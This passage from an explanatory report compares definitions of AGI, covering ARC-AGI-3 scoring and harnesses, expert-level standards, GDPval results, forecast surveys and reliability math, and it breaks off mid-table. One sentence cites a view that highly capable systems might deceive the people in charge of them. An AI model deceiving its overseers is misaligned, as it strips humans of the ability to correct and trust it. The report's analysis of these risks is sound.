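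Critics object to the scoring under either baseline. They say that squaring the ratio and giving most weight to the last levels pushes every below-human result towards zero, so the score is informative only for systems already close to the baseline. They add that the cap hides how far a system exceeds the baseline, and that the baseline is noisy because it rests on a handful of players per level. Their most serious complaint is that the foundation labels human performance as 100% without working out what the average player would score.

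The foundation's own data support that last complaint. It lists 342 plays of the 25 games it has made public, and 145 of those plays (42%) ended with the whole game solved. In 15 of the games, fewer than half of the players finished. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one. The claim is true of people collectively, just as people collectively can do all the jobs on Nilsson's list.

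The new baseline's "median player" is the median among only those who completed the level. If ten people try a level and four or five complete it, the baseline is the third-best of the ten. In five of the public games, only two or three people finished, so for the last level, which carries the most weight, the median finisher is still the second-best player, as before the change.

If everyone who tried a game counts, the median player's score is limited by how many levels that player completed. In the public game with the code name sp80, two of the 12 players completed all six levels, and the median player completed two. The first two levels carry 3 of the 21 points of weight, so that player could score at most 14%, even with perfect efficiency. The same calculation is possible for 24 of the 25 public games. On average, a player who got as far as the median player in each game could score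 at most about 66%, and playing any level less efficiently than the baseline could lower that score.

It is reasonable to leave out the people who didn't finish, because nobody knows how many actions they would have needed, and some of them may have stopped trying. The typical unsuccessful attempt lasted about six minutes, although players could continue for at least 20, and a solved game earned them only $5. With more time or a larger reward, more of them would probably have finished. But a baseline that excludes them measures how efficiently successful players learn a game, and a typical member of the public did not succeed in most of the public games.

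*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) selected its players even more strictly. It recorded people thinking aloud as they played the public games, admitted only those who first beat a practice game within ten minutes, and analysed only the games that people completed. This selection suits a study of how people succeed, but the results would be a demanding baseline if used to represent the general public.

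### Scores from March to December 2026

At launch, the best of the leading models scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the top score that the foundation had verified, 7.78%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI objected that the test was holding its model back. Every model needs a harness, the software that shows it the state of the game and passes on its moves. In the foundation's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one public game, cd82, when the company let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. No leading model on the official leaderboard had solved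 more than the first level. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game solved all six levels.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it with both harnesses on 55 unpublished games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning. Many people compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. With that harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

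By December, newer models had raised both kinds of score. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the results by set-up.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | — |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. When a model has two scores, *Results* shows the higher one.

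The foundation keeps the standard harness because the harness treats all companies' models alike, and because the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. This makes sense for comparing models with each other, but the provider adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person. The people in San Francisco had no notepad, but they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move and had to rely on written notes would also do worse.

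With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it used about half as many. The baseline comes from people who completed the level, so the model did better than a group that was more successful than the typical player. It therefore comfortably meets the typical-human standard on these tasks. The foundation calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that the model is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and are far simpler than the real world.

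Even the 62.7% score may not be below a typical person's. The median player could have scored at most about 66% on the public games, and less after any deduction for inefficiency. The unpublished games are harder for both people and machines. This comparison is rough because it uses two different sets of games and some players gave up early. But it is a better guide than the official scale, on which 62.7% looks like a little under two-thirds of human ability.

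Scores in the middle of the scale are also easy to misread as mediocre play on every level. An AI agent described in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) averaged 59.4% on the public games. It cleared 143 of the 183 levels and matched or beat the human baseline on two-thirds of the ones it cleared. Most of the missing points came from levels it never finished. The foundation saw a similar pattern in leading models, which tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game.

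ARC Prize says that a score of 100% means matching or beating the median human on every level, but since April the rules have not required that. In a five-level game, a system could take twice as many actions as the baseline on level 2 and earn the maximum on the other four. Its weighted average would be 103%, which the rules reduce to 100%. This is a sensible way to treat one bad level, but GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score therefore doesn't prove that it matched or beat the baseline on every level.

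### Whether people and machines took the same test

People and AI systems received the games in different forms, although the foundation says the information was identical. A person looks at a coloured picture, whereas a model typically receives the grid as thousands of numbers that stand for colours. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested how much this difference matters by rewriting the logic of five public games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored below 1% on the official test, cleared every level of all five. People who played these versions no longer had an advantage in the number of actions needed.

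The text versions weren't exact copies, because some puzzles depend on space, and the rewriting may have made them easier. The foundation also has evidence to the contrary. With a harness built by Duke University researchers, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game, tr87, so it could evidently read the grid well enough to play. It scored zero on another game, bp35, with the same harness. The foundation concludes that hand-built strategies don't carry over to games their designers haven't seen. But bp35 was also one of the hardest games for people, with only two solving it in 14 attempts, so its difficulty may explain part of the gap.

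The people tested and the AI systems also differ in preparation. Zeng and colleagues report scoring 99% on the public games with a harness designed for this kind of task. Their method reruns any game that scores below 80% with a second model and keeps the better result, whereas the people in San Francisco had one attempt. The foundation has not verified the score and does not count results on the public games as evidence of progress towards AGI. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system for the benchmark's annual competition that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using a freely available model and a single graphics card. Its designers did not train it on the test games, but they built it for games of this type.

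The designers of such systems know that the player will have to discover hidden rules, so they can write instructions or tools for doing so, which first-time human players don't have. A closer human equivalent would be the median person after training, such as someone who had practised on the 25 public games before trying the private ones.

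## Definitions that require matching or exceeding experts

A typical person can become a specialist with enough training, but many definitions of AGI compare machines with people who are already specialists. People often group these definitions under the label "expert-level" or "superhuman" AI, although some are much harder to satisfy than others.

An expert definition requires a machine to reach a particular level of expert performance in most or all fields of mental work. In tax advice, for example, the machine might have to advise clients about as well as the median professional, match the few best advisers in the world, or beat every one of them. A definition could instead require it to outdo a large accounting firm, where advisers, lawyers and clerks split up a complicated case and check one another's work.

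### From a competent professional to a whole organisation

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, defines AGI in its briefing *AGI* as AI that can take over the great majority of non-physical work "at an expert level", including complicated projects that last for months. Most experts are not leading figures in their field, so "expert level" most naturally means the level of a competent professional. The inclusion of long projects makes the definition harder to meet than that phrase suggests. For example, a system that drafts a contract as well as a lawyer would not qualify if it couldn't handle a six-month lawsuit from start to finish.

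OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which is compatible with two different thresholds. If "humans" means the people who ordinarily do each job, a system qualifies by doing most jobs somewhat better than a competent professional. Todd reads the charter roughly this way, as describing an AI that employers would rather hire for almost any job. Morris and colleagues place the threshold much higher, closest to their level for systems at the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

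The charter's other terms are also open to dispute. If physical jobs count as economically valuable work, and desk jobs produce less than half of the value, a system that outperformed everyone at desk jobs would not be AGI. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. The charter also requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so a system that did excellent work only under close supervision would not qualify. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of jobs or autonomy. In April 2026 the company published new principles that put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

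Other definitions compare machines with the top specialists in each field. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses "top-human-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI. As Todd summarises it, a TED-AI equals or beats the best human specialists at nearly every mental task, so matching them is enough despite the word "dominating".

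The oldest expert definition is also one of the strictest. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good chose this level because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is very similar, requiring it to be "much smarter" than the best human brains.

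"Far surpass" and "much smarter" both call for a margin, and neither Good nor Bostrom gives its size. The AI Futures Project does. In its definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI), the gap between the machine and the best human is twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. If $m$ is the median professional's ability and $b$ is the best human's, the machine has to reach

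$$b + 2(b - m)$$

Suppose the median translator scores 50 on some scale and the best translator scores 80. A TED-AI then needs 80, and an ASI needs 140. The rule works only on a scale with no ceiling. If the median proofreader catches 97% of errors and the best catches 99%, an ASI would have to catch 103%. The definition requires the margin at "virtually all" tasks, which may allow a few exceptions, but much ordinary work has a ceiling.

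*From AGI to ASI* defines superintelligence as outperforming large organisations of people. A machine could be better than any living chemist and still develop fewer drugs than a company with 10,000 employees, while thousands of copies of a weaker machine might overtake the company. Amodei compares each copy with one prizewinner, but he imagines millions of copies at work, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A definition that uses an organisation as the benchmark therefore has to specify whether the organisation competes with one copy of the system or with all the copies its owner can run.

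| What the machine must match or beat in each field | Definitions closest to it |
|---|---|
| A competent professional | METR's AGI; OpenAI's charter, read leniently |
| The top specialists | Amodei's powerful AI; TED-AI |
| Every human, by a wide margin | Good's ultraintelligent machine; Bostrom's superintelligence; the AI Futures Project's ASI |
| Large organisations | Superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI* |

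### The "Levels of AGI" framework

Morris and colleagues put most of these standards in one framework, which rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how many kinds of task it does that well). A narrow system handles one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

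| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | The grammar checker Grammarly | None |
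| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system at level 2 is a "Competent AGI", and one at level 5 is an artificial superintelligence. To be rated at a level, a system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may do far better on some. In 2023, ChatGPT was already competent at short essays and simple coding, but it was still an Emerging AGI because it was weaker at most other tasks, such as mathematics.

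Competent AGI is a stricter standard than the ordinary median person, because "skilled adults" excludes everyone who lacks the skill. The size of the difference depends on how rare the skill is. If a share $s$ of adults have the skill, and all of them do better than the people without it, then a system at percentile $p$ among skilled adults (written as a fraction) has this percentile among all adults:

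$$1 - s(1 - p)$$

| Share of adults with the skill | Competent (50th) | Expert (90th) | Exceptional (99th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55th | 91st | 99.1st |
| 50% | 75th | 95th | 99.5th |
| 5% | 97.5th | 99.5th | 99.95th |

In many countries nearly every adult can read, so a system rated Competent at reading is only a little above the median person. But if one adult in 20 can do bookkeeping, a system rated Competent at it does better than 97.5% of adults.

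It is not always clear who counts as skilled. For chess, the group could be everyone who knows the rules or only those who play in tournaments, and the medians of those two groups are far apart. Morris and colleagues also apply their own rule inconsistently. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but their definition requires it to beat 90% of the people who can draw.

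"Levels of AGI" doesn't specify what share of tasks counts as "most". It describes the expected share as "a very high percentage", but probably not 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. The choice of number can change a system's rating by two levels. For example, a system might take 100 tests and reach the 99th percentile on 30, fall between the 90th and 99th on 30, fall between the 50th and 90th on 30, and score below the median on 10. If "most" means more than half, this system is an Expert AGI, because it reaches the 90th percentile on 60 tests. It is a Competent AGI if "most" means 80%, and only an Emerging AGI if "most" means 95%.

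Some tasks might matter more than others. Morris and colleagues want a benchmark to include the ability to learn new skills, to know when to ask for help and to understand what people are thinking. They leave open whether a system must pass these tests to reach a given level. They don't offer a benchmark, but say any good one would have to keep adding tasks because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do.

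The framework separates ability from autonomy, which has its own six-step scale, from work done without AI to an AI that acts entirely by itself. The owner of a very capable system may still use it as a tool that a person controls. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, includes autonomy in its definition of AGI.

### Why experts might be the right comparison

Modern societies depend on people with years of training, such as surgeons and anaesthetists. A machine that knew only as much medicine as a randomly chosen adult could not do their jobs. If the term AGI is supposed to mark the point at which machines start to change the economy, machines should be compared with the people who now do the work.

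Todd argues that an AI system remains a tool if it can do less than people can, and makes its users more productive as earlier tools did. If it can do almost everything people can, it is more like an addition to the workforce, or even a new species. Economic growth stayed at about 2% a year through the introduction of electricity, computers and the internet. Todd thinks AGI could break that pattern because it could also do research, including on AI itself, and might fit 100 years of scientific progress into ten.

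Risk is a second reason to define AGI by expert-level ability. METR attributes the severe risks of AGI to its expert-level ability to pursue arbitrary goals, including malicious ones. An expert could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers, but most people couldn't. Morris and colleagues expect large-scale job losses at the Expert level, and think that threats to human survival are most likely to appear at the Exceptional level and above, where a system might deceive the people in charge of it. Some other risks shrink as ability grows, because an Expert system is less likely than a Competent one to botch a task.

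The economic argument is persuasive, but it supports a lower bar than many expert definitions set. A firm doesn't need the best bookkeeper in the world, so a machine as good as the median bookkeeper could take the job if it were cheap enough. Even that bar may be too high. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) describes a hypothetical AI that replaces all hairdressers by offering haircuts that are slightly worse but very cheap.

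The argument from danger has a different weakness. An attacker needs expert help in only one field, and gains nothing if the system is also an expert in accountancy and film editing. METR accepts that systems short of AGI could cause the same harms to a lesser degree, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the stronger claim that dangerous abilities may come before AGI under any definition. By September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported that the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With its safeguards off, the model could use previously unknown flaws to break into well-protected web browsers. A government that waited for expert ability in most fields before acting would have responded too late to this danger. AI companies' own safety rules avoid this problem because they mostly respond to particular dangerous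 abilities.

### Whether the expert bar turns AGI into superintelligence

Critics object that no human could meet this standard. A good lawyer usually can't nurse a patient or edit a film, and few people are experts in three unrelated fields.

Even with a lower required level of skill, no person would meet the definition. Competent AGI requires only the median performance of skilled adults, but the group of skilled adults changes with every task, from lawyers to nurses to film editors, and nobody has learned more than a small fraction of the skills that people have. The breadth of the requirement rules out humans, so the objection applies to definitions that require a machine to match ordinary professionals in most fields as well as to those that require it to match Nobel Prize winners. Nobody could pass Nilsson's employment test alone either, although people could pass it collectively.

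Defenders of the expert bar can reply that a definition of AGI need not describe human intelligence. Someone who wants to know when machines could do most office work has to compare them with the specialists who do it. This is a fair answer, but a machine that met the expert bar would be at the level of a workforce, and calling it "human-level" may lead people to picture something much less capable.

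Whether expert-level AGI is the same thing as superintelligence depends on which expert standard is used. A machine with the skills of a competent tax adviser, nurse and engineer would have a range of skills that no person has, and it would probably be far better than people at some of its tasks. But it could still be worse than the best people in each field, in which case it would not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

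Matching experts and exceeding them are much closer together when the experts are the top specialists. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, only the top 1% of skilled adults separates Exceptional AGI from superintelligence, which is two people in a field of 200. A TED-AI already equals the best of them, so any improvement would take it past everyone. The AI Futures Project distinguishes TED-AI from superintelligence only because its definition of superintelligence requires a large margin, like the 60 points between the two translating machines above.

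### Testing models against professionals

The most direct attempt so far to check whether a machine matches experts is GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI named after gross domestic product. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of the US economy. From those sectors, they chose 44 occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of computer work, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and hotel concierges.

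People from those occupations then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. They had at least four years of experience, and 14 on average. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a well-designed guide to booking the club's guest houses. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

The researchers ran blind comparisons for 220 of the tasks. A grader from the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work, then ranked the work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each AI model produced three versions of every piece of work, and three graders judged each version against the human expert's, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

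The best model in the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the experts. A 2026 conference poster by the same researchers, also titled *GDPval*, reports about 74% for the top model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports the highest figures.

| Model | Wins or ties against experts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
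| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The "wins or ties" measure favors the model because it counts every tie as a success. If a model wins 30% of its comparisons, ties 30% and loses 40%, it scores 60%, although graders preferred the human more often. The poster treats 50% on this measure as parity, which is right only if there are no ties. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, shows the share of outright wins by default. In April, though, GPT-5.5 lost only about 15% of its comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless about 70% or more were ties.

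OpenAI recruited experts with a record of promotion and professional recognition, so they were probably better than the median member of their occupation. GPT-5.5 therefore meets the competent-professional standard on these tasks. Its score doesn't show that it is at the 85th percentile of professionals in each field, because the score is an average over occupations. A model that beat every expert in 85% of the occupations and no expert in the rest would get the same score as one that beat 85% of the experts in every occupation.

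Patwardhan and colleagues warn that graders might have recognised some models by their style despite the blinding, since OpenAI's models used many dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts who judged the same pair of pieces also agreed only 71% of the time.

GDPval is more seriously limited by the kind of work it tests. The model receives everything it needs at the start and submits one finished piece of work, whereas a real professional often has to find out what the client wants. GDPval leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, on unwritten knowledge or on a firm's private software. The models did worse when the instructions gave less context. A few tasks would take an expert several weeks, but the average is seven hours, far shorter than the months-long projects in METR's definition.

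OpenAI has since stopped reporting wins or ties in its main announcements. For GPT-5.6 Sol in July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave results on GDPval-AA v2, a version of the test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns the results of many pairwise contests into one number for each competitor. Under the usual formula, a competitor rated $d$ points above an opponent can expect to win this share of their contests, with a tie counted as half a win:

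$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes a scale set so that human experts' work rates about 1,000. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of 1,748 would mean that it beats an expert about 99% of the time. GPT-5.5, at 1,494, would win about 94% of the time, a bigger lead than in OpenAI's own figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro's preview version rates 962, which implies that it wins only 45% of the time, although Gemini 3.1 Pro won or tied two-thirds of its comparisons on OpenAI's list. GDPval-AA and OpenAI's test share their source material, so the gaps must come largely from how each test runs the models and judges their work. In the first version of GDPval-AA, for instance, an AI model judged the work. OpenAI's experimental AI grader, a different one, agreed with human experts 66% of the time.

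By the autumn, the leading models on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* had nearly equal scores. Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full 1,857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 1,856, each with a margin of error of about 25 points. On version 2 of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor, though it improved on several other tests of professional work.

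OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra omits GDPval and reports results for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows in 55 fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6%. The announcement gives no human score, so we can't tell from these scores whether the models are above or below professionals on longer work. The best models of 2026 produce better work than experienced professionals on clearly specified office tasks that take about a day. There is still no comparable test for the months-long projects in METR's definition.

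### How the wording changes forecasts

Surveys of AI researchers show how much the definition affects the expected arrival date. The largest surveys ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to judge the feasibility of such machines, not their adoption. The surveys also ask about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

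| Median year for a 50% chance | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |

These dates, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports, are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation at once or soon afterwards. Yet in 2023 the researchers put the two events 69 years apart. The forecasting report explains the gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the survey by Katja Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. A better explanation is that people picture different things when they read "every task" and "every occupation". They may imagine a list of separate problems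 for the first, and surgeons, plumbers and priests for the second.

The milestone's name also causes confusion, because Müller and Bostrom gave the same name to their "typical human" definition, which is far easier to meet than beating human workers at every task. The forecasting report uses both definitions for the same 2047 date, in different chapters. A reader who relied on the wrong chapter's definition would badly misunderstand what the researchers had predicted.

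All of these answers are out of date. The 2023 respondents had seen GPT-4 but none of the models that outperform professionals on GDPval, and their median date for the first milestone was already 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that asked experts about more specific events. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 at around 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at around 30% or lower.

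Forecasting websites give earlier dates than the 2023 survey, partly because they use easier definitions. On Metaculus, where members of the public predict future events, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Its questions must eventually be settled, so the site defines AGI by a short list of concrete achievements. A system could manage all of them without being better than human workers at every task, so the Metaculus forecast and the survey's forecast of 2047 could both be right.

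## Reliability as part of the definition

A definition can specify which people a system must match without specifying how often the system may fail. A translator who produced nonsense one time in ten would soon lose clients, even if the rest of the work was excellent, but a machine with the same record could do well on a test that averages its results.

In 2022, Gary Marcus defined AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to ...". Marcus dates this wording to May 2023 in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, but *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, which he wrote with Ernest Davis in 2023, dates it to 2022.

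In 2023, Legg wrote that an AGI should do better than typical people on nearly every mental task. Marcus replied that this was like lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, he pointed out that people are bad at multiplying long numbers, yet he would never buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person, or even the best person, because he expects a calculator to be right every time.

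### The calculator argument

With its unstated step filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. We judge a machine by whether it does what it is for.
2. A calculator is for getting sums right, so nobody wants one that is merely better at sums than the average person.
3. An AGI is also a machine, and it is for doing what people ask.
4. Therefore, beating the average person is the wrong bar for AGI.

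The premises are about what makes a good product, but the conclusion is about what counts as AGI. A car that breaks down every week is still a car, and an AI system that makes too many mistakes to be worth buying might still be generally intelligent. Plenty of people can't do long division, and we still consider them generally intelligent.

Calculators are also unusual among machines. People expect a calculator to be right every time because error-free calculators are easy to find, but nobody expects that of a weather forecast. Buyers compare a machine with the best alternative they have, which for a legal brief or a diagnosis is a professional who sometimes makes mistakes. So even as advice to buyers, the argument supports requiring perfection only where it is available, and a standard near the reliability of competent professionals elsewhere.

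Marcus's definition requires only reliability "comparable to" that of human intelligence, yet he also writes that no real AGI would fail at multidigit arithmetic. These standards conflict if people are bad at long multiplication, because a machine with human reliability could then be bad at it too. The example matters less by 2026, since a model that can write a program can use it to do arithmetic, but the conflict remains.

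Marcus suggests a better requirement in the same post, which is that an AGI should do what people ask of it, decline what it can't do, and "have the wisdom to know the difference". An ordinary person asked to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head will refuse or go and find a calculator. A system that confidently gives a wrong product lacks that person's rough idea of their own limits. Knowing one's limits is a mental ability, so it can reasonably be part of a definition of intelligence. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues that any definition should include at least the average human. Adding Marcus's requirement is compatible with that, as long as the definition doesn't require more self-knowledge than ordinary people have.

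### Who moved the goalposts

Marcus also accused Legg of quietly changing the definition. Marcus says he offered his own wording in 2022 and asked Legg about it, and Legg did not disagree. He later wrote that Legg and Goertzel had both "signed off" on it. He had also offered Elon Musk a bet on AGI with five tests, only three of which ordinary untrained people could pass, and says the field generally found these criteria reasonable. Marcus therefore saw a standard of beating ordinary people as a retreat from what everyone had accepted 18 months earlier.

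Marcus is right that Legg's 2023 wording leaves out reliability. But the typical-human standard is older than Marcus's definition. Morris and colleagues cite work by Legg from 2008 and by Goertzel from 2014 for the description of AGI as a machine that can do what people can typically do. Marcus's wording also refers to "human intelligence" without specifying which human. Legg could have accepted Marcus's definition in 2022, with a typical person in mind, and written his own in 2023 without changing his view.

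Marcus also makes Legg's standard sound weaker than it is. He paraphrases it as beating most untrained people "most of the time", and elsewhere in the post as beating them on "many tasks". Legg wrote "virtually all" tasks, without the qualifier "most of the time".

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), Marcus argues that researchers had long understood AGI to include robustness, and cites the mathematical measure of intelligence that Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. But that measure doesn't require an agent to be consistent at anything, although failures do lower its total. If two environments have equal weight, an agent that succeeds half the time in both gets the same total as one that always succeeds in one and never in the other.

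Others accuse Marcus of moving the goalposts. Todd (2025), in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, recalls that in January 2020 Marcus published a set of easy problems that OpenAI's GPT-2 could not solve. Two years later GPT-3 could solve most of them, so Marcus wrote a list of 15 new ones, and a year after that GPT-4 could solve most of those. Marcus answers that his definition has never changed. Both accounts can be true, because the definition had no measurable threshold and the lists of failures ended up serving as its tests.

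Replacing the list can be fair, because nobody has a complete inventory of what makes human intelligence general, and a critic may notice a missing ability only once machines have the others. But if a definition can't be tested, no one can show that its requirements have changed. Marcus has since accepted firmer commitments, including a bet on fixed criteria with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. He is also one of the many co-authors of the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which scores each system.

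### Four things called reliability

When people call a system unreliable, they may mean any of four things. Suppose a company uses an AI system to pay its invoices.

| Property | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | What share of tasks does it get right? | It pays 90 invoices in 100 correctly |
| Consistency | Does it succeed every time it repeats a task? | It reads one invoice correctly on six tries out of ten |
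| Severity of the worst errors | How bad can a mistake be? | It sends £50,000 to a fraudster |
| Declining | Does it leave alone what it can't do? | It passes illegible invoices to a clerk |

A system can have a high success rate but make expensive mistakes. If a system pays 99% of invoices correctly and each mistake costs the company £10, mistakes cost an average of 10p per invoice. If another system pays 99.9% correctly but each mistake costs £50,000, the average is £50 per invoice, 500 times as much.

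Occasional success is also easy to confuse with consistent success. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released that February, on software tasks from METR. The set included 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but Cotra counts only four that it solved reliably. Its success rate is therefore 74% if occasional success counts and 21% if the model must be reliable.

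An average success rate hides this difference. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds about half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeds on about a third of these tasks, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it has a 50% chance on each mixed task, it will succeed in five out of five attempts on about 34% of tasks overall. A model with a 50% chance on every task would do so on only 3%. GPT-5 is therefore much more consistent than its average alone would indicate, and a user who learns which tasks it always gets right can rely on it for those.

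### How small error rates add up

A small error rate at each step becomes a large failure rate over a long task. If a system gets each of $n$ steps right with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is $p^n$.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

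A system that gets 99% of single steps right will fail most 100-step tasks, while one that gets 99.9% right will complete about nine in ten, even though their scores on a single-step test are almost the same. To complete 99% of its 100-step tasks, a system can make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

The same reasoning works with time in place of steps. If a system is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, and it succeeds half the time on tasks of length $h$, its chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

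$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

A task's "length" here means the time a person would need to do it. If $h$ is ten hours, the system reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about 3.2 hours, and 99% only on tasks of about nine minutes. A company that needs 99% reliability could not give this system even a 15-minute task without checking its work.

These calculations assume that errors are independent and that the system never corrects them. If a system gets 99% of steps right, then finds and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective rate is 99.9%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. People also depend on correcting their mistakes. Programmers rarely write 100 correct lines in a row, but they run the program, see it crash and fix it.

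Errors may also share a cause. A system that misunderstands the instructions one time in ten, and otherwise makes no mistakes, succeeds 90% of the time whether the task has ten steps or 1,000. But an unnoticed mistake can lead to more mistakes, as when a wrong figure in the first sheet of a set of accounts makes all the later ones wrong. The chance of failure then rises with each step, and the simple formula overestimates the chance of success on long tasks.

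### What METR's time horizons show

METR introduced its time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths, in human time, at which the curve passes 50% and 80%. They measure task difficulty rather than the model's working time, since models usually finish a task several times faster than people.

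Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column shows the 80% horizon each model would have if it failed at a constant rate.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
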